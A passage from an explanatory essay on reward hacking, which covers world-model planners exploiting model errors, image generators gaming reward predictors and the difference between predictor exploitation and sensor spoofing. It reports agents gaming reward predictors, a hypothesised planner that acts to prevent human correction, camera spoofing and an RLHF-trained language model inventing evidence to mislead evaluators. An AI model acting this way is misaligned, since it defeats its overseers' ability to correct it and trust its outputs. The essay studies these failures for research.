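3. The planner keeps the best 30 sequences and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.

The planner repeats this 30 times and returns the average of its final distribution as the plan. Researchers usually test a planner by running that final plan or by letting the agent replan as it goes. Tian and colleagues instead executed the current plan in the simulator after every round, always from the same starting point, to see whether the search had found a working plan and then moved away from it.

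On a task called Wall, where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the search often found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

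Tian and colleagues also compared candidates within a round. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the difference in predicted distance between two candidates also appeared in the simulator. After 20 rounds only 44% did, and the rest was model error. The planner had already exploited most of the real differences and was choosing candidates largely on the basis of the world model's errors, as expected from the optimiser's curse.

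The cause on Wall was a mismatch in the training data, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model had a normal validation error, but it learned both rates and so underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The winning plans therefore used actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner lost again fell from 52% to 5%, and its final success rate rose to 82%.

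An obvious precaution is to forbid actions larger than any in the training data. On Wall this reduced the loss from 52% to 37%, but on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, it left the loss at 16%. Most of the actions on Cube were already within that limit, but the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the world model mispredicted.

The researchers also could not identify the bad plans from the predictions. On Wall, the predicted distance separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance, and nearly all the failing plans had predicted endings that looked as realistic as genuine images. This should be expected, because the search selected for endings that look like the goal.

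Seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. So exploitation was common but far from universal, even among planners of the same design.

Acting in the simulator and then planning again recovered some of the losses. On Cube, replanning raised success from 64% to 70%. On Wall, the agent reached 88% success by its second plan, although the standard procedure there stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. These results fit the idea that acting on a false prediction exposes it, provided that the first attempt leaves the agent able to try again.

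Tian and colleagues' own fix relies on a plan having a list of actions, which an image lacks. A small network infers the total action that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. On Wall, this raised the success rate of the final plan from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It would not catch the foil or the photograph, because the robot's actions really would produce those images.

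Other planners have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) covers planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions in whichever direction most improves the predicted result. This drives the world model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large, and small early errors accumulate as the prediction runs forward. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) described the general problem earlier, in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents in small simulated environments often did best when they didn't fully optimise against their learned model.

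Theory also suggests that any imperfect world model will have some exploitable error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. A corresponding result holds for reward functions. If the list of policies is finite, at least one imperfect reward function avoids reversing the order of any two policies, except in degenerate cases, but there may be no such world model.

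A reversal may involve two policies of almost equal value, or two that no optimiser would compare, so the theorem doesn't predict how much harm a planner will do. The paper therefore also defines a weaker notion that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a sufficiently accurate world model avoids larger reversals.

### Inputs that the agent can actually produce

Leike and colleagues observe that an agent must bring about its adversarial inputs through actions, which narrows the problem considerably. A planner may imagine an impossible image and score it highly, but the robot's actions can't produce that image. The actual result will be a surprise, though it may not be as harmless as the tap on the table.

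How much protection this gives depends on what the agent can do. A robot in a bare room with fixed lighting can produce few strange images, but it can produce more if it has a lamp and foil. A language model can write any text, so if its reward predictor reads only that text, the model can trigger nearly every mistake the predictor makes.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training language models with automatic judges, likewise treats a systematic false positive as exploitable only if the policy can reach whatever triggers it. In one experiment it covers, a model training on mathematics problems found wrong answers that its judge would sometimes accept. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. An empty answer is about the easiest output to produce, and no competent reader would mistake it for a solution.

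The synthesis also covers a reward predictor that resisted gradient search, a standard way of finding adversarial inputs, but failed when a policy optimised against it. A predictor that withstands one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to an optimiser that explores differently. The inputs that a predictor overrates can also look ordinary. *Robometer* reports that a competing robotic reward predictor frequently gave the maximum score when a robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene.

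### The frozen predictor in Atari

In the best-known early demonstration, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. A reward predictor took screen images as input and learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips using the hidden game score, so the labels reflected the real objective.

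Normally the agent and the predictor trained together, and new comparisons covered the agent's latest behavior. To test the finished predictor, the researchers froze the one from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Having a fully trained predictor from the start should have made learning easier for the new agent.

The agent did not do significantly better in any game. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the plotted runs show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapses. The agent had found behaviour that the predictor overrated. In the same year, Leike and colleagues used the result as their example of gaming a reward predictor.

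This was predictor exploitation because the agent could only play the game, so the screen still showed the play accurately, and the program that supplied the labels would have marked the exploitative play down. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the predictor was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, the agent's performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but new labels then corrected the predictor.

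### Whether new labels come in time

One argument against relying on continued labelling, the easy remedy suggested by the Atari result, concerns agents that plan. The argument assumes nearly ideal conditions for the designer. A perfect judge of outcomes exists, but consulting it at every step is impractical. A reward predictor therefore learns from the judge while the agent trains, and the agent tries to maximise the predictor's score, with no hidden aim.

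The reward predictor's training examples cover a tiny part of the space of possible situations. Its scores for other situations depend on how it happens to generalise, and the space is so large that some bad situation may well score higher than every good one. When researchers search for the image that a classifier rates most dog-like, the result isn't a picture of a dog. A capable agent could run the same kind of search on its reward predictor. For instance, it could obtain the predictor's parameters, compute which situation would score highest, and then work out how to bring that situation about.

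In Atari, an agent had to play badly many times before the exploit dominated its behaviour, so people had time to correct the predictor with new labels. A planner can find an exploit in simulation before ever trying it in the real world. If the first real attempt does irreversible damage, the corrected label comes too late. The planner might even foresee the correction and act to prevent it, because the current predictor gives a lower score to futures in which people mark down the plan it rates highest.

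The harm depends on what the overrated situations are like. A better predictor might give its highest scores to situations that are slightly odd but still good, in which case the designer would lose only a little value. The argument shows only that low error on the training examples is no reason to think the top-scoring situation won't be catastrophic. The argument also requires the planner to have a world model good enough to foresee the exploit. A planner like the one on Wall would often fail to reach the high-scoring outcome it predicted.

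### Agents that aim for a high grade

A broader argument applies to any design in which one component proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer searches for the plans with the highest grades. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A perfect proposer picks the plan with the highest estimate, so diamonds matter only insofar as they raise that estimate. A plan that makes the grader overestimate is then as good as one that makes more diamonds, and it probably takes less effort.

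To see the difference, suppose one child wants to work hard at school and another wants his mother to judge that he works hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgement, such as a well-timed remark at dinner, and shifts his effort to that. The first child can also misjudge how hard he is working, but he has no reason to look for ways to be mistaken.

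On this view, simplifying the goal doesn't help, because a grader for planting flowers has blind spots just as a grader for human welfare does, and the proposer searches for them in both cases. A smarter grader helps only if it stays ahead of that search. Extra graders or penalties for suspicious plans become part of what the proposer has to satisfy.

The argument doesn't depend on reward tampering. The grader could be a fixed mathematical function that takes a plan and the agent's beliefs and returns an expected number of diamonds. Such a function need not exist physically, so the agent can't break into it or alter it. The agent may also gain nothing from covering a camera if the function scores the predicted state of the box instead of the camera's image. But it can still search for the plan on which the function is most wrong. A designer could therefore remove every incentive to spoof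 a sensor without reducing predictor exploitation.

The argument is about an agent that pursues grades when it makes decisions. It doesn't cover a policy that was only shaped by grades during training, as in the dog-breeding comparison. Such a policy can still keep habits it learned from the predictor's mistakes, as the Atari agents did.

### How hard real optimisers search

The most practical reply is that real optimisers don't consider every possible plan. Someone comparing three projects for next month may overestimate one and choose badly, but the error is likely to be modest. In the diamond robot example, one of ten worthless plans wins about once in 75 searches. The curse has its full effect only on an agent that searches an enormous space and always picks the plan with the top score.

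The experiments partly support this. Six of Tian and colleagues' 13 combinations lost few or none of the problems they had solved. On Wall, tripling the number of candidates per round changed the success rate from 39% to 45%, which wasn't a significant difference, but doubling the number of rounds reduced it to 28%. The damage therefore came from repeatedly narrowing the search around whatever had scored best so far, rather than from searching more widely.

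But the limit on search protects only while it stays in place, and designers have a reason to loosen it because more search finds better plans in many tasks. The same planner did best after 11 rounds and much worse after 30, and nothing in its predictions showed when its performance began to fall. Restricting the search to a short list of plans that people have already approved would remove the danger, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a planner.

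Another reply is that an optimiser can exploit some errors and still improve. In *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video world model, several comparison runs partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. Training in imagination still produced real gains, including a more stable grasp, and the paper concludes that such gains are possible as long as false predictions don't dominate the updates that matter on real trajectories. *HaWMPO* (2026) takes a similar view of the risk and reduces the influence of imagined actions that look heavily hallucinated. Both papers treat exploitation as a problem to limit, which is reasonable for a robot that can drop an object and try again. The argument about irreversible plans concerns agents that can't recover from a first failure, and none of these experiments tested such an agent.

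## Image generators trained against image reward models

An image generator produces the reward predictor's input directly, whereas a robot has to arrange a physical scene for a camera to record. Given a prompt such as "six turtles", the generator produces an image, and the reward predictor scores it, usually with the prompt as a second input. The image is itself the product the user wanted, so there is no underlying scene for it to misrepresent.

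The observation error is therefore zero for every image, so any wrong score must be a predictor error. This is the clearest case of predictor exploitation because a person who has the prompt and the image has all the evidence there is.

An image generator has already learned to produce images like those in its original training data, so at first it is very unlikely to produce most of the images that would fool a predictor. Training on the predictor's scores gradually changes which images it is likely to produce.

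### Two ways to train a generator on a score

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps until an image appears. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, groups methods for training these models on a reward by whether they use the reward predictor's gradient.

The gradient tells the optimiser how a small change to each pixel would change the score. In the gradient route, training follows this information back from the score to the image and from the image to the generator's parameters *θ*:

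d*R*/d*θ* = (d*R*/d*x*) · (d*x*/d*θ*)

where *x* is the image and *R* its score. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which the negated score serves as the loss that training reduces. Tracing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so ReFL, an early method, traces it through only one late step. A later method, DRaFT, scores the finished image and can trace the gradient back through the last few steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, argues that reinforcement learning wastes useful information when a gradient is available.

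The other route uses only the scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. The generator produces a batch of images, the predictor scores them, and training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely. This works even when the score has no usable gradient, as with the size of an image file.

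### Does following the gradient make exploitation worse?

Following a reward model's gradient should raise its score much faster than trying random changes. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level changes the score by 0.00001. If every number moves one level in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is about 7.9, and a person would probably see no difference. If every number moves one level in a random direction, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.009. The gradient gives the helpful direction for every number at once, while random variation finds it slowly. Real predictors are less regular than this, and a generator can't set each pixel independently, but the advantage is still large.

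Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, make the same comparison with adversarial inputs. They define a predictor's sharpness as the average of

*r*(*x*) − min *r*(*x* + *ε*)

where *ε* is any change to the image below a fixed small size. A sharp predictor is one whose score drops a long way after a tiny change. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available generator, by the gradient route and found that sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores of two other preference predictors, which they used as stand-ins for human opinion. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate anyway, so these figures are weak evidence of a cause. It is more informative that taking the gradient from a smoothed version of the predictor reduced the exploitation.

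*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) notes that the two routes estimate the same gradient on average if both use the same random denoising steps. The score route's estimate is noisier because of random variation between images, and its usual algorithms also limit the size of each update. On this account, the score route should reach many of the same exploits, but later.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues also compared the two routes directly by training a generator that takes 8 steps to match the output of one that takes 256, with the similarity between the two images as the reward. Both routes had the same reward, starting point and budget. They measured the results by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. When one model measured similarity, the score route reached 18.8 and the gradient route 21.7. When four models did, the scores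 were 18.6 and 19.8, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the score route. The gradient runs also used a shortened gradient and denoising steps without random noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route, and a worse FID doesn't necessarily come from exploitation.

Human raters give stronger evidence. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained one generator in five ways on ImageReward, a predictor of human preference, and asked people to compare the resulting images (*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*).

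| Training method | Uses the gradient? | ImageReward score | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.17 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.29 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.82 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.85 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.44 | 2 |
| RAFT (training on its own best-scored images) | No | 0.34 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score, but people ranked it fourth, and its images were overloaded with detail and fine-grained noise. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because it scored almost the same as reinforcement learning, and people still liked its images less. However, the winning reinforcement learning method was the researchers' own, and it included a term that kept training the generator on ordinary images, which may account for some of its lead. RAFT, which like reinforcement learning uses only scores, came last after its training became unstable.

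*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists a higher risk of exploitation as a drawback of the gradient route. The evidence supports this as a tendency, but the score route can also be exploited. In *GARDO* (2025), a generator trained on scores alone learned to satisfy a text-recognition reward while its image quality fell. The score route also accepts rewards that the gradient route can't use, such as a count of detected objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that exploitation is typically more severe with checkable rewards of this kind than with preference scores. Comparisons across papers therefore often mix the effect of the route with the effect of the reward.

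### Text drawn for a judge to read

The best-known early exploit came from the score route. Black and colleagues used a reward predictor in which LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, described each picture and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This worked well for many prompts, and pictures of animals washing dishes or playing chess came to match the request much more closely.

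When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator scored more easily by writing the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The reference judge would count eight turtles and mark the image down, but the lettering was close enough to "six turtles" to influence LLaVA's description. No gradient from LLaVA reached the generator, so the generator must have produced some rough lettering by chance, received a better score and then produced more.

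Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such exploits. For their example images, they looked through the saved versions of each generator and used the last one before its output began to deteriorate.

### Four rewards for one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied the score route more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

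- HPS, a predictor of human preference;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt;
- ORM, a language model with image input that others had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

During training, they also tracked several predictors that were not being used to reward the generator. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the image contained the right things. The scores collapsed shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the reward in use but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. Three further predictors showed no consistent rise under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

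The images changed in matching ways. Training against HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours, and training against the detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues also found structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether reward predictors penalise such artefacts, they assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. The last column below counts a tie as half a correct answer, so random guessing would score 50%.

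| Predictor | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
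| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and the detector have similar percentages in the middle of the table, but they fail in different ways. HPS always scored one image higher than the other, but it favoured the clean one hardly more often than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and favoured the clean one in 46 of the other 59. A generator trained on the detector would therefore gain or lose little reward by duplicating a limb. MANIQA and the aesthetic score favoured the flawed image in most pairs, so training on them could encourage artefacts.

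### What ArtifactReward added

The last row of the table, ArtifactReward, is Hong and colleagues' own addition. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no", relative to "yes", when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers refined the prompt from a one-line question without retraining the model. They used an automatic procedure that collected the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, proposed better instructions and kept the ones that worked best. They do not report keeping the 202 test pairs separate from those images, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

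They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings for the images on the WISE benchmark, for versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters.

| Reward | 1B alone | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B alone | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
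| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in every case. The match to the prompt usually improved slightly too, while the aesthetic rating often fell, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. These ratings come from another model, which could miss some of the same flaws that ArtifactReward misses.

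In the columns without ArtifactReward, the smaller model became more realistic under every reward, despite its artefacts. The larger model became less realistic under HPS and the detector, but not under the other two rewards. So a generator can exploit its reward predictor and still improve overall, especially if it started out weak.

### Why a second reward helps only in part

Adding two scores cancels an exploit only if one score falls by more than the other rises. Suppose over-saturated colours raise a preference score by 2 and lower a detector's score by 0.5. The sum still rises by 1.5, so the generator keeps making the colours brighter. Hong and colleagues saw this pattern when they combined HPS with the detector, because most of the gain still came from HPS. If a third arm on a generated person changes neither score, the sum doesn't penalise it.

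Adding a second reward can work well when it measures something the first one misses. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, a generator trained only to include the requested objects began to leave out the background. Adding a preference score brought back richer scenes and kept the objects.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tracked how rewards conflicted over time. They trained a generator by the gradient route on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP gives the higher score to the image people prefer in only 60% of pairs, compared with 88% for HP, the best predictor they tested.

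| Training step | CLIP | ICT (fit to the prompt) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.4% | +0.3% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 300 | +6.6% | +4.5% | −2.6% | −1.0% |
| 400 | +7.3% | +6.2% | −2.8% | −4.4% |

HP barely fell over the first 200 steps. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. ICT, a much more accurate predictor than CLIP, kept rising, so the images probably fit their prompts better, but people would probably have liked them less.

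Ba and colleagues argue that weak predictors like CLIP are easier to exploit, and that a weighted sum only partly suppresses the problem. They also blame using one target score for all prompts, since some prompts allow much higher scores than others. That explanation is hard to accept as stated, because the target in their loss formula is a constant and does not affect the gradient.

### Ordinary images with overlooked flaws

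Few of these images look like strange inputs. Garish sunsets and empty backgrounds don't resemble the blotches made with foil and a lamp, and generators produced misshapen hands long before anyone trained them on rewards. One could therefore object that the generators haven't exploited the reward predictors. On this view, the predictors never learned to penalise certain common flaws, and training them on examples of those flaws would fix the problem.

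An image counts as predictor exploitation if the predictor scores it higher than the reference judge would, whether or not it looks strange. But the judge's score depends on the question the judge is asked. HPS is supposed to predict which image people prefer, so it is wrong if it gives the higher score to a picture with a duplicated limb. The object detector only checks for the objects named in the prompt, so if the prompt asks for a handbag and a toaster, and both appear on a blank background, its high score is correct. A perfect detector would give the same score, because the designer chose a question that leaves out part of what users want.

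In an even clearer case of this from 2023, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that have a large file size after compression, and it ended up producing pure noise. Noise does compress badly, so the measurement was accurate. Papers on image generation commonly call all of these cases reward hacking, but better training of the predictor would fix only those in which it mispredicts what it was trained to predict.

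The objection is strongest for the artefacts. Hong and colleagues found that the ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully during training under any of the existing rewards. Training therefore failed to remove artefacts, but this doesn't show that it added them. The detector's many ties suggest that a generator trained on it had little to gain from adding artefacts. About 200 labelled images were also enough to train a much better model for scoring artefacts, as one would expect if the main problem was a gap in what the predictors had learned.

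It is weaker for the saturated colours and the misspelt turtles, because they became more common as training rewarded them. An ordinary flaw can still be an adversarial input if the search selects it for its score. This is how the optimiser's curse turns occasional errors into typical ones. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of score-based methods, describes over-saturated colours and artefacts appearing late in training while the reward is still rising.

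Some failures don't show in any single image. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes generators that settle on a few styles and colour schemes that score well. Each picture may deserve its score, and the reference judge, who sees one picture at a time, would find nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted a generator to depict people with varied skin tones, and they solved it by scoring whole batches of images.

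## How to tell which of the two has happened

With an image generator, every wrong score comes from the predictor, but with a robot, a wrong score can come from the predictor, a misleading camera view, or both. We can work out how much each contributes by comparing three numbers for the same attempt: the predictor's score *R*(*o*) for the observation *o*, the reference judge's score *J*(*o*) for *o*, and the true reward *r*(*s*) for the state of the world *s*.

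*R*(*o*) − *r*(*s*) = [*R*(*o*) − *J*(*o*)] + [*J*(*o*) − *r*(*s*)]

The first bracket is the predictor error, and the second is the observation error. This split is our own, not a standard result. The equation holds for any value of *J* because *J* cancels out, so the split is useful only if the judge's score is meaningful.

Two papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements train the reward predictor, come close to the same idea. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward used in training, the rating that a person with limited time would give, and the reward that the designers really want, which untimed experts usually establish. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define an overestimation error for a whole attempt:

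*E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*)

Here *G* is the true total reward, and *G*_obs is the total a person would expect from the observations alone. The expression equals the observation error when that error is positive.

### Three failures in numbers

Suppose the judge's score is the probability it assigns to the diamond being in the box. In each of these cases the box is empty, so the true reward is 0.

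| What the camera records | Predictor's score | Judge's score | Predictor error | Observation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a diamond in the box | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| A meaningless pattern of light | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| A crude drawing of a diamond in the box | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If further training made the predictor agree exactly with the judge, the pattern's score would fall to 0, but the photograph's score would rise to 1.00. The drawing combines both problems. The judge thinks it is probably not a diamond but allows a 30% chance that it is a real one in bad light, so the same training would cut the drawing's score from 0.90 to 0.30. The rest of the error would remain until somebody uncovered the lens.

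The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the printing dots in the photograph lower the predictor's score to 0.10. The total error is then only 0.10, the sum of an observation error of 1.00 and a predictor error of −0.90. An engineer who compared the score only with the true reward would see little wrong. If the engineer then trained the predictor to ignore printing dots, the photograph would earn a high reward.

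These numbers are meaningful only if the predictor, the judge and the true reward share a scale. A predictor trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, so we should apply the split to the gap between two attempts. Suppose the predictor scores the photograph two points above an attempt in which the robot visibly dropped the diamond. If the judge would also put the photograph two points ahead, and the two attempts are in fact equally worthless, the whole gap is observation error.

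### The split as a change in the data

Distribution shift occurs when a model's data in use differ from its training data. One kind is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to label cartoons. Another kind is concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) defines this strictly, requiring that the distribution of inputs stay the same.

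Predictor exploitation resembles covariate shift. The robot produces an unfamiliar pattern of light that shows no diamond, just as it would have shown none during training. Covariate shift also includes cases where a rare input becomes common, so the input that the predictor overrates doesn't have to be entirely new.

In sensor spoofing, a familiar observation is no longer a reliable sign of what it indicated in training. Suppose the training set contains 500 images that show a diamond in the box, and the diamond was really there each time. The robot then learns to use the photograph and produces 1,000 more such images, 900 with the photograph and 100 with a real diamond. The chance that such an image shows a real diamond has fallen from 100% to 10%. If the print is good enough, no predictor that sees only the image can tell the 900 from the 100.

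This isn't strictly concept shift, because images of success also become more common, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows for concept shifts that change the inputs too. It describes concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to every change in the relation between inputs and labels.

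These terms are hard to apply to an entirely new pattern. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when new inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The training data fix the probability of success only for images that could have occurred in training. For blotches that could not have occurred, any probability is consistent with the data, so the data can't establish that their meaning has stayed the same. We need the reference judge to establish that they show no diamond.

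Chen and Xia repair the measure by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. Their method works on raw inputs or on a model's internal representation of them. I would be careful with the internal representation here, because a predictor that overrates the blotches may well represent them much like real successes. The method would then pair blotches with successes that have different labels and register a concept shift, even though the camera had worked properly.

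### Two practical checks

We can estimate both errors for a few attempts, even though the judge is imaginary and the true reward is hard to measure. That difficulty is why we use a predictor.

You can estimate the predictor error by showing the recorded observation to a better judge, such as an expert with plenty of time. To estimate the observation error, you can inspect the same state of the world through a sensor that the agent has not tampered with, or look at it directly.

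| Better judge, same image | Untouched sensor, same state | Likely explanation of the high score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The robot did the task |
| Success | Failure | Observation error, as with the photograph |
| Failure | Failure | Predictor error, as with the pattern of light |
| Failure | Success | The image hides a real success, and the predictor was right by luck or through a clue the judge missed |

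A crude drawing would leave the better judge unsure, so it falls between the second and third rows.

The other sensor has to record at the same moment as the camera, because the robot may later take down the photograph or put a real diamond in the box. The camera's image can be examined later if the recording is kept. If there is time to check only some attempts, those with the highest scores are the best ones to check, since selecting for high scores also tends to select overrated attempts. That sample will find failures efficiently but exaggerate how common they are overall.

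The second check also depends on the sensor being untouched, which is a stronger condition than several sensors agreeing. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of short programs in which a software "vault" holds a diamond that a robber may take. The three measurements of the vault are its greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

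In one of these programs, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness stays behind. Other code has already replaced the shine measurement and the printed description with fixed answers. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there.

Among the 20,000 training programs that allow tampering, 40% have three positive measurements and a diamond, and 10% have three positive measurements and no diamond. So when all three measurements are positive, the diamond is missing one time in five. Roger and colleagues chose these proportions, so they don't estimate how often real systems would fool every sensor. But they do show that a second camera is good evidence only if we have some reason to think the agent couldn't affect it, such as a locked door or the agent not knowing that the camera exists.

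### Whose judgement counts

The split depends on an idealised judge, so two people could fill in different numbers, and for the drawing this would matter. If the judge gave it 0.50 instead of 0.30, the predictor error would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and the observation error would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, making the observation error the larger share. The photograph and the pattern are less sensitive. A judge who gave the photograph only 0.80, or the pattern as much as 0.10, would still attribute most of the error to the same link.

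The assumption that the sensors work as intended matters more. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI assistant who share a goal but see different things. A person "observes naively" if they act as if nobody had interfered with the observations. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, that person assumes the temperature is 37 degrees. The reference judge is naive in nearly this sense, but if the image shows a strip of tape and the edge of a print, a competent judge will still notice that the camera is pointed at a photograph.

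Lang and colleagues consider a more suspicious judge, who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. On average, this judge's estimates match the true reward. In the example with 900 photographs and 100 diamonds, the judge would give every image 0.10. The observation error would be 0.10 for each photograph and −0.90 for each diamond, which averages to zero over all 1,000 images.

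If the predictor scores a photograph at 0.98 and the suspicious judge gives it 0.10, the difference of 0.88 would count as predictor error. The spoof would appear to be mainly the predictor's fault, even though no predictor could have detected it from the image. The suspicious judge is also not much use for grading, because 0.10 is right on average but doesn't distinguish one attempt from another. Emmons and colleagues show more generally that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs despite interference, but will be less certain. We therefore use a trusting judge, so that the split attributes a sensor's failure to the sensor.

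Another objection is that the people who stand in for the judge make mistakes, and an optimiser can learn to cause them. Wen and colleagues trained a language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The reward predictor imitated people's evaluations of such arguments. The researchers then gave 35 hired evaluators the passage, the question and the model's argument, with three minutes to decide which answer was right.

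Training barely changed how often the model was correct. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 65.1% of its answers after training, up from 41.0%. Random guessing would have accepted only about half. The trained model had learned to select evidence that supported its answer, or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false answers.

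The judge in the split should have enough time and skill to use all the evidence in the observation. By that standard, the wrong answers that the hurried evaluator accepted are predictor errors. The evaluator could see the passage, and groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers, so a competent reader could have found the mistakes from the same evidence. If we took the hurried evaluator as the judge instead, most of these errors would count as observation errors, and the case would look like spoofing.

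If a quick reviewer in the first check agrees with the predictor but the outcome turns out to be bad, an expert should examine the same observation more slowly before we blame the sensor. For some outputs, such as a very long proof, there may be no one competent enough to do this. The split between sensor spoofing and predictor exploitation still defines what went wrong in those cases, but we can't measure its two parts.

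### Blocked views

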